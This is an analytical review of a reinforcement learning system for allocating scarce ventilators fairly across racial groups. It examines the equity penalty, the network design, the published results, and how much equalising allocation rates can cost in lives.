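| Requests so far | Time to reach them | Difference in the day's penalty | Difference over all later days |
|---|---|---|---|
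| 100 | 8 days | 5.9 points | About 55 points |
| 1,000 | 12 weeks | 0.66 | About 11 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 years | 0.07 | About 1.3 |

The figure of 55 is too high for a policy that later corrects the imbalance, because Black patients are only five ventilators short of the White rate and could catch up within weeks. With 10,000 requests they are 500 short. That gap cannot close soon, so 1.3 is more realistic. The influence of one allocation therefore shrinks more slowly than it appears to from the daily penalty. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes giving old allocations less weight.

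### Other ways to charge for inequality

*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) bases its fairness reward on the change in unfairness at each step, instead of penalizing the level of unfairness every day. It measures unfairness as the variance across participants in how much each has received so far. It rewards a step that reduces this variance and penalizes one that increases it.

The two designs differ less than they seem to. If *F*ₜ is the fairness level on day *t* and the process has no fixed end, then

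Σ γᵗ(*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*₀

The starting level *F*₀ does not depend on the policy, so rewarding changes is equivalent to rewarding levels with a smaller weight. At γ = 0.95, a weight of 1,000 on the daily level is equivalent to 20,000 on the daily change. The two designs differ when there is an end date and no discount, because the total reward for changes then depends only on the final level, while a penalty on the level applies on every day of inequality.

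The KL penalty also differs from the demographic parity ratio (DPR), which Li and colleagues used to evaluate the finished system. The penalty weights each group by its share of requests, while the DPR compares only the highest and lowest rates. In the example, the DPR is 50/80, or 62.5%. If Black patients had instead received 15 ventilators and Asian patients only 2, the DPR would be worse, at 53%, but the divergence would be smaller, at 0.0078, because Asian patients made only 5 of the 100 requests. The penalty therefore gives a system less incentive to protect a small group than its DPR might suggest.

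The divergence can be infinite at the start of a shortage, because *q*ₖ is zero while a group has requests but no ventilators. About one patient in 25 in the data was Asian. If the hospital refused the first Asian patient, the penalty would stay infinite until another Asian patient received a ventilator, regardless of how the hospital treated everyone else.

Alamdari and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their doughnut simulation by adding 1 to each count before taking logarithms. Another solution is to swap *p* and *q* in the KL formula, which makes the divergence finite as soon as anyone has received a ventilator. If a group made 5% of the requests and received nothing, and the other groups had equal rates, the penalty would then be 51 points a day at *λ* = 1,000.

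### One row for each patient

An ordinary deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in the state and returns a Q-value for every possible action. With 64 beds, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) ways to assign ones and zeros before any constraints apply. Even with 20 beds, the ordinary network in Li and colleagues' tests had more than a billion parameters and did not fit in the memory of one graphics processor.

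They instead arrange the state as a table with one row per patient. Each row contains the patient's features, the marker for being on a ventilator, and a copy of all eight counts. The table goes into a transformer, a neural network whose attention layers combine information across rows, so the estimate for one patient can depend on who else is waiting. The network has no information about row order, so it cannot learn to favour whoever is in the first bed.

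For each patient, the network outputs one contribution to the Q-value if the patient is ventilated and another if not. The Q-value of an allocation is the sum of the relevant contributions, one for each patient. With 64 beds, the network needs only 128 outputs.

Subtracting the second number from the first gives the estimated benefit of ventilating that patient. It includes everything in the reward, so it covers the patient's chance of survival, how long the machine will be in use and the effect on equity. Because the Q-values are sums, the best allocation gives the free machines to the patients with the largest benefits. The hospital with seven free ventilators and twelve new patients can calculate twelve benefits and choose the seven largest instead of comparing 792 allocations.

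In the first version of the work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023), a patient also needed an estimated benefit of at least zero to get a ventilator. With a large equity weight, this rule could leave ventilators idle. Suppose only the White patient in the example is waiting. Treating him adds 1 point to that day's penalty and also raises the penalty on later days. If these increases total more than the 2 points for saving his life, his estimated benefit is negative, and he dies even though a ventilator is free. The 2025 version's algorithm ranks patients without this threshold, so it uses every free ventilator as long as someone needs one.

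### Why the network must know each patient's group

The counts given to the network show that Black patients have received ventilators less often than White patients. The network can use this information to change who gets a ventilator only if its input also identifies which waiting patients are Black.

If race and ethnicity were missing from the rows, a Black patient and a White patient with the same age, organ scores and other features would have identical rows, since the eight counts are the same for every patient. The network would return the same two numbers for both, and the ranking could not favour either one. The network might still learn to use other features as a rough substitute for race and ethnicity. For example, Hispanic patients in the data were 56 years old on average and White patients 64, so favouring younger patients would tend to help Hispanic patients. But it would also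 help young White patients and do nothing for older Hispanic ones.

### Why one morning's choices share the same counts

All the patients waiting on a given morning have the same counts in their rows. The system ranks them once and allocates every free machine from that ranking, without updating the counts between allocations.

This can make it overcorrect. Suppose seven machines are free this morning, and seven of the ten untreated Black patients in the example are waiting, along with several White patients with similar prospects. Giving the first machine to a Black patient instead of a White one is worth 5.9 points that day. After five machines have gone to Black patients, both groups have a rate of 75%, and giving the sixth to a White patient would be slightly better for equity. But the ranking still uses the morning's counts. If it puts all seven Black patients first, their group ends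 the day at 85%, ten points ahead of White patients.

Attention between patients can reduce the problem, because the network can learn to estimate a smaller benefit for each Black patient when many are waiting. But the network cannot give five of seven identical patients a high value and the other two a low one, because identical rows always produce identical outputs.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a sum of separate Q-values is exact if the problem splits into parts that develop independently, the total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards, and the policy decides each part separately. Ventilator allocation meets some of these conditions. Each patient's illness develops independently, and survivors, deaths and ventilator charges all add up across patients. But the KL divergence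 is not a sum over patients, and the policy cannot decide each patient's treatment separately when giving a ventilator to one means refusing another.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a sum that gives the wrong Q-values can still rank the best action first. In Tang and colleagues' example with two simultaneous choices, the sum ranked the best action first unless the choices interfered strongly with each other. The equity term involves this kind of interference, because a second ventilator for a group that is behind improves equity less than the first.

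*BraVE* (2024) also warns that a sum can overestimate the Q-values when simultaneous choices jointly determine the next state, and that repeated training updates can make the error grow. In the ventilator model, this problem can arise only through what the patients share, mainly the counts and the supply of machines.

Li and colleagues compared their summed Q-values with the ordinary network in small simulated hospitals. With up to 12 beds, where the ordinary network was still practical, the two methods' survival rates differed by at most about half a percentage point. With 14 to 18 beds, the ordinary network did worse, possibly because it had too little data for so many actions. This is good evidence that using the sum causes few extra deaths, but the comparison measured only survival, and the sum is most likely to go wrong on equity.

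The overcorrection is probably small in practice. With 12 arrivals a day and the proportions in the data, seven or more Black patients would arrive together on only about one morning in 400. The tally is also updated the next day, so the policy can reverse a mistake. The overcorrection matters most in the first days of a shortage, when two or three machines can change a group's rate substantially.

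Allocating one machine at a time, then updating the counts and ranking the remaining patients again, would remove this limitation, though the network would need training on decisions made this way. *PairVDN* (2025) instead adds up values for pairs of choices rather than single ones, so the value of one choice can depend on another made at the same moment. Kumar and Yeoh accept the limitation in their system, which also adds up separate estimates under a resource limit. Each estimate leaves out what the other participants are doing at that step, because exploring every combination is infeasible.

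### Learning from simulated days

The network learns by comparing its Q-value for a day's allocation with a target, which is the reward for that day plus the discounted Q-value of the best allocation on the next day. Both the Q-value and the target are totals for the whole hospital. The data don't show how much each patient's ventilator contributed to the equity penalty, so the network has to learn this from many days with different patients and counts. Kumar and Yeoh make the task easier by giving each participant a separate fairness reward, based on how that participant's distance from the average has changed.

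Choosing the allocation with the highest estimated value for the next day biases the Q-values upward. Suppose three allocations are each worth 10 points, but the network estimates them at 9, 10 and 12. The highest estimate is 2 points too high, and such errors raise the Q-values over many updates. Double Q-learning, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), uses one network to choose the allocation and another to value it, because the second is less likely to overrate the same allocation.

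In the ventilator system, the second network is an older copy of the first, refreshed every 500 updates. The copy shares some of the first network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found that training two separate networks reduces overestimation further in Atari games. Overestimation matters for triage only if it differs between patients, because overestimating every patient's benefit by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. When Li and colleagues used a single network for both jobs, the average results were similar, but individual runs varied more.

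The days come from a simulator built on the records of 5,455 real admissions. Each morning it draws about 12 patients at random, and the current policy allocates the free ventilators. A patient who gets one moves through the days of their own hospital record until discharge or death. If a patient is refused, their record goes back into the pool for later use. Everyone in the records received a ventilator, so the simulator can always follow a recorded course of illness. Because admissions are drawn in random order, the training doesn't include the surges and seasons of the real pandemic.

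Training runs for 60 rounds. In each round, the system adds simulated days to a store that holds up to 16,000, then makes 1,000 updates, each on 32 days drawn from the store. Unlike Alamdari and colleagues' FairQCM, the published procedure does not replay days with different counts, although that shortcut would be valid here too.

Li and colleagues trained a separate network for every capacity from 1 to 85 ventilators, each in less than half an hour. Changing the equity weight *λ* requires retraining, because it is part of the reward. One version of Kumar and Yeoh's system uses separate networks for fairness and total benefit, so an operator can change the balance between them without retraining.

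In the main version, the system learns from its own decisions, and each round adds simulated days allocated by the latest policy. In the other version, an existing protocol, such as the multiprinciple one, makes all the decisions, and the network learns from a fixed set of results. This is closer to what a hospital faces early in a crisis, when it has records of its committee's decisions but cannot experiment on patients.

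The choice of protocol affects what the network can learn about equity. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on a lottery's decisions saved about as many lives as the main version but treated the groups less equally. They attribute this to the lottery's fairness, since it rarely produces very unequal allocations and so gave the network too few examples to learn how heavily the reward penalises them.

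## What did the ventilator experiment find about equity and survival?

Li and colleagues' network treated the four groups much more evenly with the counts and the equity penalty than without them, and slightly more patients survived. The small gain in survival probably reflects a weakness in the network trained without the penalty, because adding a second goal cannot raise the number of lives that the best policy could save.

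### Fifteen months of patients, forty ventilators

The records come from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in and around Chicago. They cover adults who were on a ventilator in intensive care between March 2020 and January 2023, except those who needed one for more than 30 days. Li and colleagues split the 11,773 admissions by date. They trained the network on the first 5,455, up to mid-July 2021, used the next 1,047 to choose settings, and tested it on the 5,271 from mid-October 2021 onwards. Splitting by date is a stricter test than splitting at random because the network is tested on patients admitted after those it was trained on, as it would be used in a hospital.

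In the test, patients arrive on their real dates, so demand rises and falls as it did at the time. Each day, a protocol allocates the available ventilators. As in training, patients who get a ventilator follow their recorded course and everyone else dies. Each protocol ran ten times with different random seeds, and the networks trained from scratch for each run.

The main results are for 40 ventilators, which Li and colleagues describe as about 50% scarcity because patients needed 85 on the busiest day in the validation and test periods. Every protocol still met at least 75% of requests, because most days were much quieter. The test period had 5,271 patients over 458 days. At 4.8 days per patient, they would have needed about 55 ventilators on an average day, and 40 ventilators cover 72% of that.

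A protocol can do better than 72% by choosing patients who will need the machine for less time. Forty machines provide at most 18,320 days of ventilation over the period. The lottery treated about 3,985 patients, for an average of at most 4.6 days each, and the network with the equity penalty treated about 4,317, for an average of at most 4.2 days.

### More survivors through faster turnover

In the table, the plain network has neither counts nor an equity penalty, and the equity network has both. The decision tree, from Grand-Clément and colleagues, sorts patients into two priority levels by age, body mass index and SOFA score. All figures are percentages, averaged over the ten runs.

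| Protocol | Normalised survival | DPR | Allocation rate, all | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.17 | 96.89 | 75.60 | 74.95 | 75.65 | 76.08 | 75.68 |
| Decision tree | 76.16 | 94.35 | 75.81 | 79.59 | 75.14 | 77.34 | 75.58 |
| Youngest first | 77.24 | 86.39 | 75.65 | 75.59 | 81.73 | 84.44 | 72.94 |
| SOFA | 80.88 | 92.37 | 77.92 | 75.06 | 73.58 | 78.66 | 79.10 |
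| Multiprinciple | 81.99 | 90.68 | 78.34 | 77.91 | 74.33 | 81.96 | 78.81 |
| Plain network | 84.76 | 86.91 | 81.80 | 78.03 | 72.48 | 81.71 | 84.45 |
| Equity network | 85.41 | 95.24 | 81.90 | 80.01 | 79.95 | 81.26 | 82.80 |

About three quarters of the patients in the data survived, so one point of normalised survival equals roughly 39 lives over the test period. The equity network therefore saved about 400 more people than the lottery and 135 more than the multiprinciple protocol, the best of the written rules.

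The equity network saved more people than the multiprinciple protocol almost entirely because it treated 188 more patients with the same 40 ventilators. The protocol was at least as good at picking patients who would live. Dividing normalised survival by the allocation rate gives the survival of ventilated patients relative to the average patient, and this ratio was 1.047 for the protocol and 1.043 for the equity network. A fixed score does not account for how long each patient will need a ventilator, and here that omission led to more deaths than any error in predicting who would survive.

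Li and colleagues repeated the comparison at every capacity from 1 to 85 ventilators. On average across these capacities, the networks saved more lives than the written protocols. Only the lottery and the networks with an equity penalty kept the groups' rates close together. The youngest-first and multiprinciple protocols favoured Hispanic patients, while SOFA and the network without the penalty favoured White patients.

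### Who gained and who lost

The equity penalty raised the allocation rate for Black patients from 72.48% to 79.95% and lowered the rate for White patients from 84.45% to 82.80%. This narrowed the gap between them from about 12 percentage points to about 3. The test included 704 Black patients and 3,465 White patients, so about 53 more Black patients and 57 fewer White patients received a ventilator. The White rate changed less because the White group is much larger. Asian patients gained about five ventilators and Hispanic patients lost about two.

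The printed DPR for the plain network, 86.91%, is slightly too high. Dividing the Black rate by the White rate gives 85.8%, and the group rates varied too little between runs for averaging to explain the difference. If the rates are right, the equity penalty improved the DPR by more than Li and colleagues report.

The equity network was still slightly less even than the lottery. White patients remained 2.85 points ahead of Black patients, compared with almost no gap under the lottery. The DPR was 95.24% for the network and 96.89% for the lottery. With ten runs each and the published standard deviations, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably real, although Li and colleagues described it as not significant in the 2023 version of the work.

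It is less clear why the plain network treated Black patients so badly. Shorter stays earn more reward, and White patients had the shortest on average. But Hispanic patients had the longest stays and the highest death rate, at 28.1%, while Black patients had the lowest death rate of the four groups, at 23.6%. On these averages alone, a policy that optimized only survival and turnover should have put Black patients ahead of Hispanic patients, but the plain network put them nine points behind. The network ranks individuals using 38 features for each, so group averages can miss differences that affect its rankings. Still, it may have underrated some Black patients who would have lived.

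### Turning up the equity weight

Li and colleagues trained the network with a range of equity weights (λ) at a capacity of 40 ventilators. Up to λ = 1,000, a larger weight made the groups' rates more equal without reducing survival. Above that, survival began to fall, and at very large weights, such as a million, the policy equalised the groups' rates, and patients' chances of survival had little influence on its decisions. They used 1,000 for all the main results.

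The equity term caused no additional deaths in the experiment, but its weight was chosen because it caused none. The same weight might cause some elsewhere. One ventilator changes the penalty less when the counts are large, so λ = 1,000 is a stronger incentive in a small hospital than in a big one.

Even so, 1,000 is a heavy weight. At the plain network's final rates, the KL divergence would be about 0.0014 and the penalty 1.4 points a day. At the equity network's rates, the penalty would be 0.1 points a day. The difference of 1.3 points a day counts as much in the reward as two lives every three days, or about 300 lives over the test period. A policy that closed the gap but lost 200 more lives would therefore have scored better than one that left the gap open. The equity network apparently avoided such losses, probably because many patients near the cut-off had similar prospects.

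### Removing parts of the reward and changing the training data

Li and colleagues also trained several altered versions of the network, again with 40 ventilators.

| Version | Normalised survival | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Equity network | 85.41% | 95.24% |
| No charge for ventilator use | 84.60% | 94.47% |
| No reward for survival | 76.02% | 95.32% |
| One network instead of two for the Q-value targets | 84.32% | 94.54% |
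| Trained only on the first three months | 83.70% | 94.58% |
| Trained on multiprinciple decisions | 85.29% | 95.27% |
| Trained on youngest-first decisions | 85.24% | 94.70% |
| Trained on SOFA decisions | 85.14% | 92.15% |
| Trained on lottery decisions | 85.30% | 91.73% |
| Each patient scored alone, no equity penalty | 83.39% | 88.91% |

Without the reward for survival, the network saved hardly more people than a lottery. Removing the penalty for ventilator use lowered survival by less than a percentage point. That penalty looked much more important in the 2023 version, which reported survival of 80.02% for the network without it and 82.83% for the full network. The 80.02% is probably a misprint for 82.02%. All the other survival figures that appear in both versions rose by exactly 2.58 points between them, except the lottery's, which rose by 2.94. The allocation rates stayed the same.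 Li and colleagues do not explain the rise. A change of scale would have raised the higher figures more than the lower ones, so it looks as if they added a fixed number of survivors to each result. The difference between the plain and equity networks is 0.65 points in both versions.

The version that scores each patient alone, without information about who else was waiting, beat the multiprinciple protocol, the best of the written protocols, by 1.4 points. The plain network, which takes the other patients into account, gained another 1.4. So about half of the plain network's advantage over that protocol came from assessing each patient better, and about half from considering patients together.

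In the versions trained on past decisions, the protocol used for those decisions barely affected survival, but it did affect equity. Li and colleagues attribute the unevenness of the network trained on lottery decisions to the lottery's fairness. The same explanation would fit SOFA, the next most even of the four protocols, whose network was almost as uneven. The SOFA network is the relevant one for a state whose official protocol is based on SOFA.

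The network trained on only the first three months of the pandemic, about a fifth of the data, lost 1.7 points of survival but still beat every written protocol.

### Taking ventilators back

Li and colleagues also ran the test with daily reassessment, in which every ventilator is allocated again each morning and a patient can lose one to someone with better prospects. Survival rose under every protocol, from 81.99% to 88.46% for the multiprinciple protocol and from 85.41% to 90.53% for the equity network.

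The plain network reached 90.44% with reassessment, so the equity network's lead shrank from 0.65 points to 0.09, which is well within the variation between runs. The DPR still improved, from 95.08% to 98.51%.

These DPRs are not comparable with those in the main test. Allocation rates were around 95% under reassessment, although 40 machines are too few to give 95% of these patients a full course of treatment. The rates probably count each patient's request again every day, so most requests would come from patients already on a ventilator, and the protocol refuses only a few. When rates are this close to 100%, their ratio makes large differences in refusals look small. With the plain network, the protocol refused 7.3% of requests from Hispanic patients and 4.0% of those from White patients. With the equity penalty, it refused 5.1% and 4.5%.

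### If some patients survive without a ventilator

All these results depend on the usual assumption that a patient who is refused a ventilator dies. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, which compared a priority score with a lottery over 10,000 simulated trials, also counted every survivor who missed out on a ventilator as an extra death. Walsh and colleagues made the same assumption, then tested it by assuming instead that 10% or 30% of the refused patients who had survived in reality would survive without a ventilator.

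Li and colleagues varied the probability of death after a refusal from 100% to 10%. Each cell of the table shows normalised survival followed by the DPR.

| Protocol | Refusal always fatal | Fatal in 50% of cases | Fatal in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 82.86% / 98.98% | 86.37% / 98.52% | 94.27% / 97.49% |
| SOFA | 87.74% / 98.04% | 90.50% / 97.58% | 95.91% / 94.12% |
| Multiprinciple | 88.40% / 96.46% | 90.87% / 95.95% | 96.12% / 94.00% |
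| Equity network | 90.54% / 98.54% | 92.44% / 98.23% | 96.36% / 98.10% |

The equity network stayed ahead throughout, but its lead over the multiprinciple protocol shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. The first column matches the results with daily reassessment, so these runs evidently allowed it too. They did not include the plain network, so they can't be used to measure how much equity reduces survival when refusal is not always fatal.

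More fundamentally, assuming that every refusal is fatal can give the wrong patient priority, and varying a single probability of death doesn't fix this. Triage should depend on how much a ventilator improves a patient's chances. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 60% without, while another has 60% with and 5% without. The ventilator adds 30 points for the first and 55 for the second, so it should go to the second. If the simulation treats every refusal as fatal, the first patient looks like the better choice, at 90 against 60. Using the same probability of death for everyone keeps that order. The error matters only if less sick patients could manage without a ventilator more often. That is plausible, but these records can't be used to estimate how often, because every patient in them was ventilated.

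If the groups differ in how sick they are when they reach intensive care, the same error would also distort the estimate of how much treating them equally lowers survival.

### Was equity free?

Li and colleagues conclude that the equity penalty does not compromise the network's ability to save lives. The penalty even seems to have improved survival, which rose by 0.65 points, or about 26 people.

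The equity term cannot have raised the best attainable survival. The counts of past allocations contain nothing that would help a policy that only tries to save lives, and the plain network could have made any choices the equity network made. If the equity network saved more people, the plain network failed to find the best policy.

The plain network could have failed for more than one reason. Training is imperfect, so it may have learned a worse policy. The reward also differs from the test measure: it discounts later survivors and penalises ventilator use, while normalised survival counts every survivor equally. A network could therefore maximise its reward and still save fewer people. Finally, the simulated days used for training had no surges, whereas the test did.

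Ordinary training imperfections are large enough to explain the gain in survival. Replacing the two networks used for Q-value targets with one lowered survival by 1.09 points, more than the equity penalty appeared to add. With daily reassessment, the gain nearly vanished. More specifically, the plain network may have undervalued Black patients, who made up only 871 of the 5,455 patients in the training data, and the penalty may have happened to correct this. Survival figures for each group would help settle the question, but the published tables give only allocation rates by group.

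The ten seeds make the result look more certain than it is. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.24 points, so the gain of 0.65 is around six standard errors and would almost certainly appear again if someone retrained both networks and tested them on the same patients. But every run used the same 5,271 patients, so the variation between seeds reflects chance in training and, for the written protocols, in the tie-breaking lotteries, but not chance in who got sick.

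A rough calculation shows how much the result could depend on which patients were included. Suppose the two networks disagreed about 400 patients, 300 of whom would have survived with a ventilator. If the networks were equally good, each of those 300 would be as likely to count in favour of one as the other. The difference in survivors would have a standard deviation of √300, or about 17 lives. The observed gain of 26 is only one and a half times that, so the equity network could easily have come out slightly behind with patients from a different 15 months.

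On these assumptions, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 lives to a gain of about 60, so a large loss relative to this plain network is unlikely at λ = 1,000. The comparison cannot rule out a loss relative to the best policy without an equity penalty, because a better-trained plain network might have saved more lives than either network, and nobody knows how many the best policy would have saved.

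### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues changed two things at once between the plain network and the equity network, adding the counts to the state and the penalty to the reward.

| | No equity penalty | Equity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **No counts** | Survival 84.76%, DPR 86.91% | Not reported |
| **Counts** | Not reported | Survival 85.41%, DPR 95.24% |

None of the altered versions keeps the penalty and removes the counts, so the experiment shows that the counts and the penalty work together, but not how much of the improvement comes from the counts.

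The penalty alone, without the counts of past allocations, could plausibly have produced much of the gain in equity. The plain network's bias was steady. A lottery would give 704 Black patients an allocation rate with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so chance explains little of a 12-point gap. The network's input includes each patient's race, so a permanent preference for Black patients in close cases would remove most of a permanent disadvantage without any memory. Without the counts, the feedback during training would be noisier, because the penalty would depend on information missing from the network's state, but on average it would still favour the group that was usually behind.

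Counts matter most over short periods and in small groups, but the published results give only each group's rate over 15 months. A network with a fixed preference might match the equity network's 15-month rates and still let a group fall well behind for a month. To find out what the counts add, someone would have to train a network without them and compare the gaps between groups week by week.

The other untested combination, counts without a penalty, would also be a useful check. The counts should make no difference there, because they don't affect the reward. If survival also rose by half a point in that version, the gain would have nothing to do with equity.

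### Records from hospitals that had enough machines

Every patient in the data received a ventilator, so the records describe care under better conditions than a real shortage would allow. In a shortage, each nurse looks after more patients, and survival on a ventilator may fall. Doctors may request ventilators for fewer people. Families and doctors may also decide sooner to stop treatment, and Walsh and colleagues warn that such decisions affect how long patients in the records appear to need a ventilator.

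The mix of patients was also different, with COVID accounting for only 12% of the Northwestern patients. In Walsh and colleagues' New York data from spring 2020, 2,365 patients used 24,138 days of ventilation, or about ten days each, twice the Northwestern average. With stays that long, only about four of 40 machines would come free each day instead of eight. A network that succeeds through fast turnover would have fewer machines to reassign each day and would take longer to correct an imbalance between groups.

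Leaving out patients who needed more than 30 days of ventilation makes the test easier in a similar way. A hospital doesn't know in advance who those patients will be, and if it can't withdraw a ventilator once assigned, each of them occupies a machine for the rest of the wave.

All the patients came from one health system, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The network may have learned patterns in how Northwestern's doctors record symptoms or decide when to ventilate, and these could differ in another city. Each network also works for only one number of ventilators, so a hospital that borrowed ten machines during a crisis would have to switch to a different network, which might prioritize patients differently.

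### How far this is from use in a hospital

Few learning systems for medical decisions have got beyond tests on old records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several systems, including ones that set ventilators and manage sedation, as "Retrospective evaluation only". *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes six stages of evidence, each of which depends on the ones before. Zhao does not rate the ventilator study, but the study can be compared with the requirements for these stages.

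| Stage | What Zhao asks for | The ventilator study |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | A clinically faithful problem, with reasons for the choice of reward | Daily triage of patients whose doctors have requested a ventilator; the researchers set the equity weight |
| Identification | Records that can support the comparison | Known outcomes with a ventilator, assumed outcomes without one |
| Estimation | Estimated benefit, with uncertainty and sensible baselines | Five other protocols and later patients; uncertainty from seeds only |
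| Stress testing | Results under plausible changes | Other capacities, reassessment and non-fatal refusal; no second hospital system |
| Prospective study | Trials in the normal work of a hospital | None |
| Lifecycle | Monitoring after introduction | None |

Most medical reinforcement learning has problems at the second stage. Doctors give different treatments to sicker patients, so a treatment can look harmful in the records just because the sickest patients received it. The ventilator study largely avoids this problem because every patient received the same treatment, but it instead depends on one untested assumption about what happens to patients who are refused a ventilator.

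The study has completed part of the fourth stage. Zhao suggests varying the reward weights as a main analysis rather than a minor one, and the sweep over λ is a good start. But the sweep covers only one number of ventilators, and there is no similar published sweep for the penalty on ventilator use, which also affects the groups differently.

The fifth stage is difficult for triage because, according to Walsh and colleagues, it would be unethical to test rationing rules on real patients. But Zhao's list of prospective methods includes a silent trial, in which a system makes recommendations that nobody acts on. A hospital could run one at any time to check whether the network correctly predicts survival and length of stay for new patients. It would not show how doctors respond to the recommendations, or whether a triage committee would follow a ranking that changes with the number of Black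 and White patients treated so far.

Testing the network on another hospital's records would be easier, but there is no known replication, and no hospital is known to have used the system. Li and colleagues promised to release their code on publication, but no public copy appears to exist. According to the published version, the patient data will be available through a consortium of institutions. Walsh and colleagues have put the code for their triage strategies online, and their simulator reproduces a real surge at a different health system. The network would have to be retrained before it could be added to that simulator, because the New York hospitals had 250 usable ventilators and the largest network so far handles 85.

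## When does equity cost lives, and how many?

Equalising allocation rates means refusing a ventilator to some patients so that others can have it. How many more people die as a result depends on how much each patient would have gained from the ventilator. In Li and colleagues' test, any increase in deaths was too small to detect, but the same policy could cause a larger increase in a hospital where the groups' prospects differ more.

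### Ten ventilators for twenty patients

Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and twenty patients who need one, ten in group A and ten in group B. A patient's survival gain is the chance of surviving with a ventilator minus the chance without one. The gains run from 0.90 down to 0.45 in group A and from 0.80 down to 0.35 in group B, both in steps of 0.05, so each patient in group B has 10 percentage points less to gain than the patient of the same rank in group A.

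To save the most lives, the hospital treats the ten patients with the largest gains. Six are in group A and four in group B, and their gains add up to 7.55 expected lives. To treat the groups at equal rates, the hospital treats the five patients with the largest gains in each group, which saves 7.50 expected lives. That is 0.05 fewer, or on average one life in every twenty such allocations.

Now suppose the gains in group B run from 0.60 down to 0.15, which is 0.30 below those in group A. The best split is eight for group A and two for group B, which saves an expected 6.95 lives. Parity saves 6.50, or 0.45 fewer, and this loss is nine times as large as before.

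| Ventilators, A–B | Lives saved, 10-point difference | Lives saved, 30-point difference | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | 7.10 | 6.90 | 11% |
| 8–2 | 7.35 | **6.95** | 25% |
| 7–3 | 7.50 | 6.90 | 43% |
| 6–4 | **7.55** | 6.75 | 67% |
| 5–5 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 100% |
| 4–6 | 7.35 | 6.15 | 67% |

With the 30-point difference, the hospital needs three swaps to get from 8–2 to 5–5. The first moves a ventilator from a patient in group A with a gain of 0.55 to one in group B with a gain of 0.50, which loses 0.05 lives. The second replaces a gain of 0.60 with one of 0.45 and loses 0.15. The third replaces 0.65 with 0.40 and loses 0.25.

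The first swap is cheap because the hospital started from the allocation that saves the most lives. There, the last patient to get a ventilator and the first to miss out are nearly tied. Each further swap takes the machine from someone in group A with more to gain and gives it to someone in group B with less, so the cost rises at both ends. Here *k* swaps cost 0.05*k*² lives. More generally, if the gain falls by *s*_A from one patient to the next in group A and by *s*_B in group B, the cost is about

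½(*s*_A + *s*_B)*k*²

The number of lives lost to equity therefore depends on how many patients have prospects near the cut-off. If there are many, the hospital can make many swaps before it has to replace a patient who has good prospects with one who has poor prospects.

### The equity weight as a price

The same equity weight can produce parity in one hospital and leave a large gap in another. Suppose the reward is the expected number of lives saved, minus a weight λ for each swap still needed to reach parity. The best policy then makes every swap that loses fewer than λ expected lives. At λ = 0.10, the hospital with the 10-point difference makes its one swap and reaches parity. The hospital with the 30-point difference makes only its first swap and stops at 7–3. It reaches 6–4 at λ = 0.20 and parity only when λ is above 0.25.

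With a KL divergence as the penalty, as in the ventilator system, the last swaps are harder still to justify. As the split moves from 8–2 to parity, the divergence falls from 0.223 to 0.087, then to 0.020, then to zero. Each swap costs more lives than the one before and removes less of the penalty. The first becomes worthwhile when a full unit of divergence counts for 0.37 lives, the next at 2.2 and the last at 12. (These weights are for a single allocation, so they are not on the same scale as Li and colleagues' λ of 1,000, which applies every day.)

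Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, use prices of this kind to allocate housing. Their method predicts how well each person would do with each type of housing and subtracts a price that reflects how scarce that type is. The person joins the queue for the type with the highest result. A fairness rule raises or lowers the price for each group.

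In the ventilator example, the hospital treats patients whose survival gain reaches a cut-off. With the 30-point difference, a hospital that maximises lives saved can use one cut-off for everyone, such as 0.525. Parity requires a cut-off of about 0.675 for group A and 0.375 for group B, which are 0.15 above and below that single cut-off. A patient in group A with a gain of 0.65 therefore goes without a ventilator, while a patient in group B with a gain of 0.40 gets one.

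Tang and colleagues set the largest gap they will accept, then calculate how much survival must be given up to meet it. Li and colleagues set how much survival they will give up for a smaller gap, then find out how large a gap remains. A strict limit on the gap may lead to more deaths than anyone expected, while giving up only a little survival may leave most of the inequality in place.

### From twenty patients to five thousand

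The formula gives a rough idea of what equity might have cost in Li and colleagues' test, where the penalty moved about 55 ventilators from White to Black patients over 15 months. Suppose the plain network had maximised lives, and the survival gains in each group lay evenly across a 50-point range. With 704 Black and 3,465 White patients, neighbouring patients would differ very little, and 55 swaps would cost

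½(0.5/704 + 0.5/3,465) × 55² ≈ 1.3 lives

Comparing the two networks could not have detected a loss this small, because chance differences in who fell ill could shift the result by about 17 lives. The assumptions are crude, but the gains would have to be very unevenly distributed for the loss to reach even ten lives.

The estimate leaves out how long each patient needs the ventilator. Suppose a hospital has 120 days of ventilation to allocate and 30 patients in each group need it. Treatment raises every patient's chance of survival by 0.6, but patients in group A need four days and those in group B need six. Treating only group A saves 18 lives. Treating the groups at equal rates means treating 12 patients in each, which saves 14.4 lives, or 20% fewer.

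Here every swap causes the same loss of life, because patients within a group are identical. Real patients vary, so some in group B would need the machine for only a few days, and the early swaps would again cause little loss of life. Still, Hispanic patients in the Northwestern data stayed on a ventilator about two days longer on average than White patients, so the number of lives lost could be higher than an estimate based only on the number of patients.

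### Scarcity raises the price

In the example with the 30-point difference, parity with ten ventilators saves 6% fewer lives than the maximum possible. With four ventilators, the lives-maximising hospital would give all of them to group A, and parity would save 12% fewer lives. With 16 ventilators, parity would save 4% fewer, and with 20 it would save just as many because everyone gets one.

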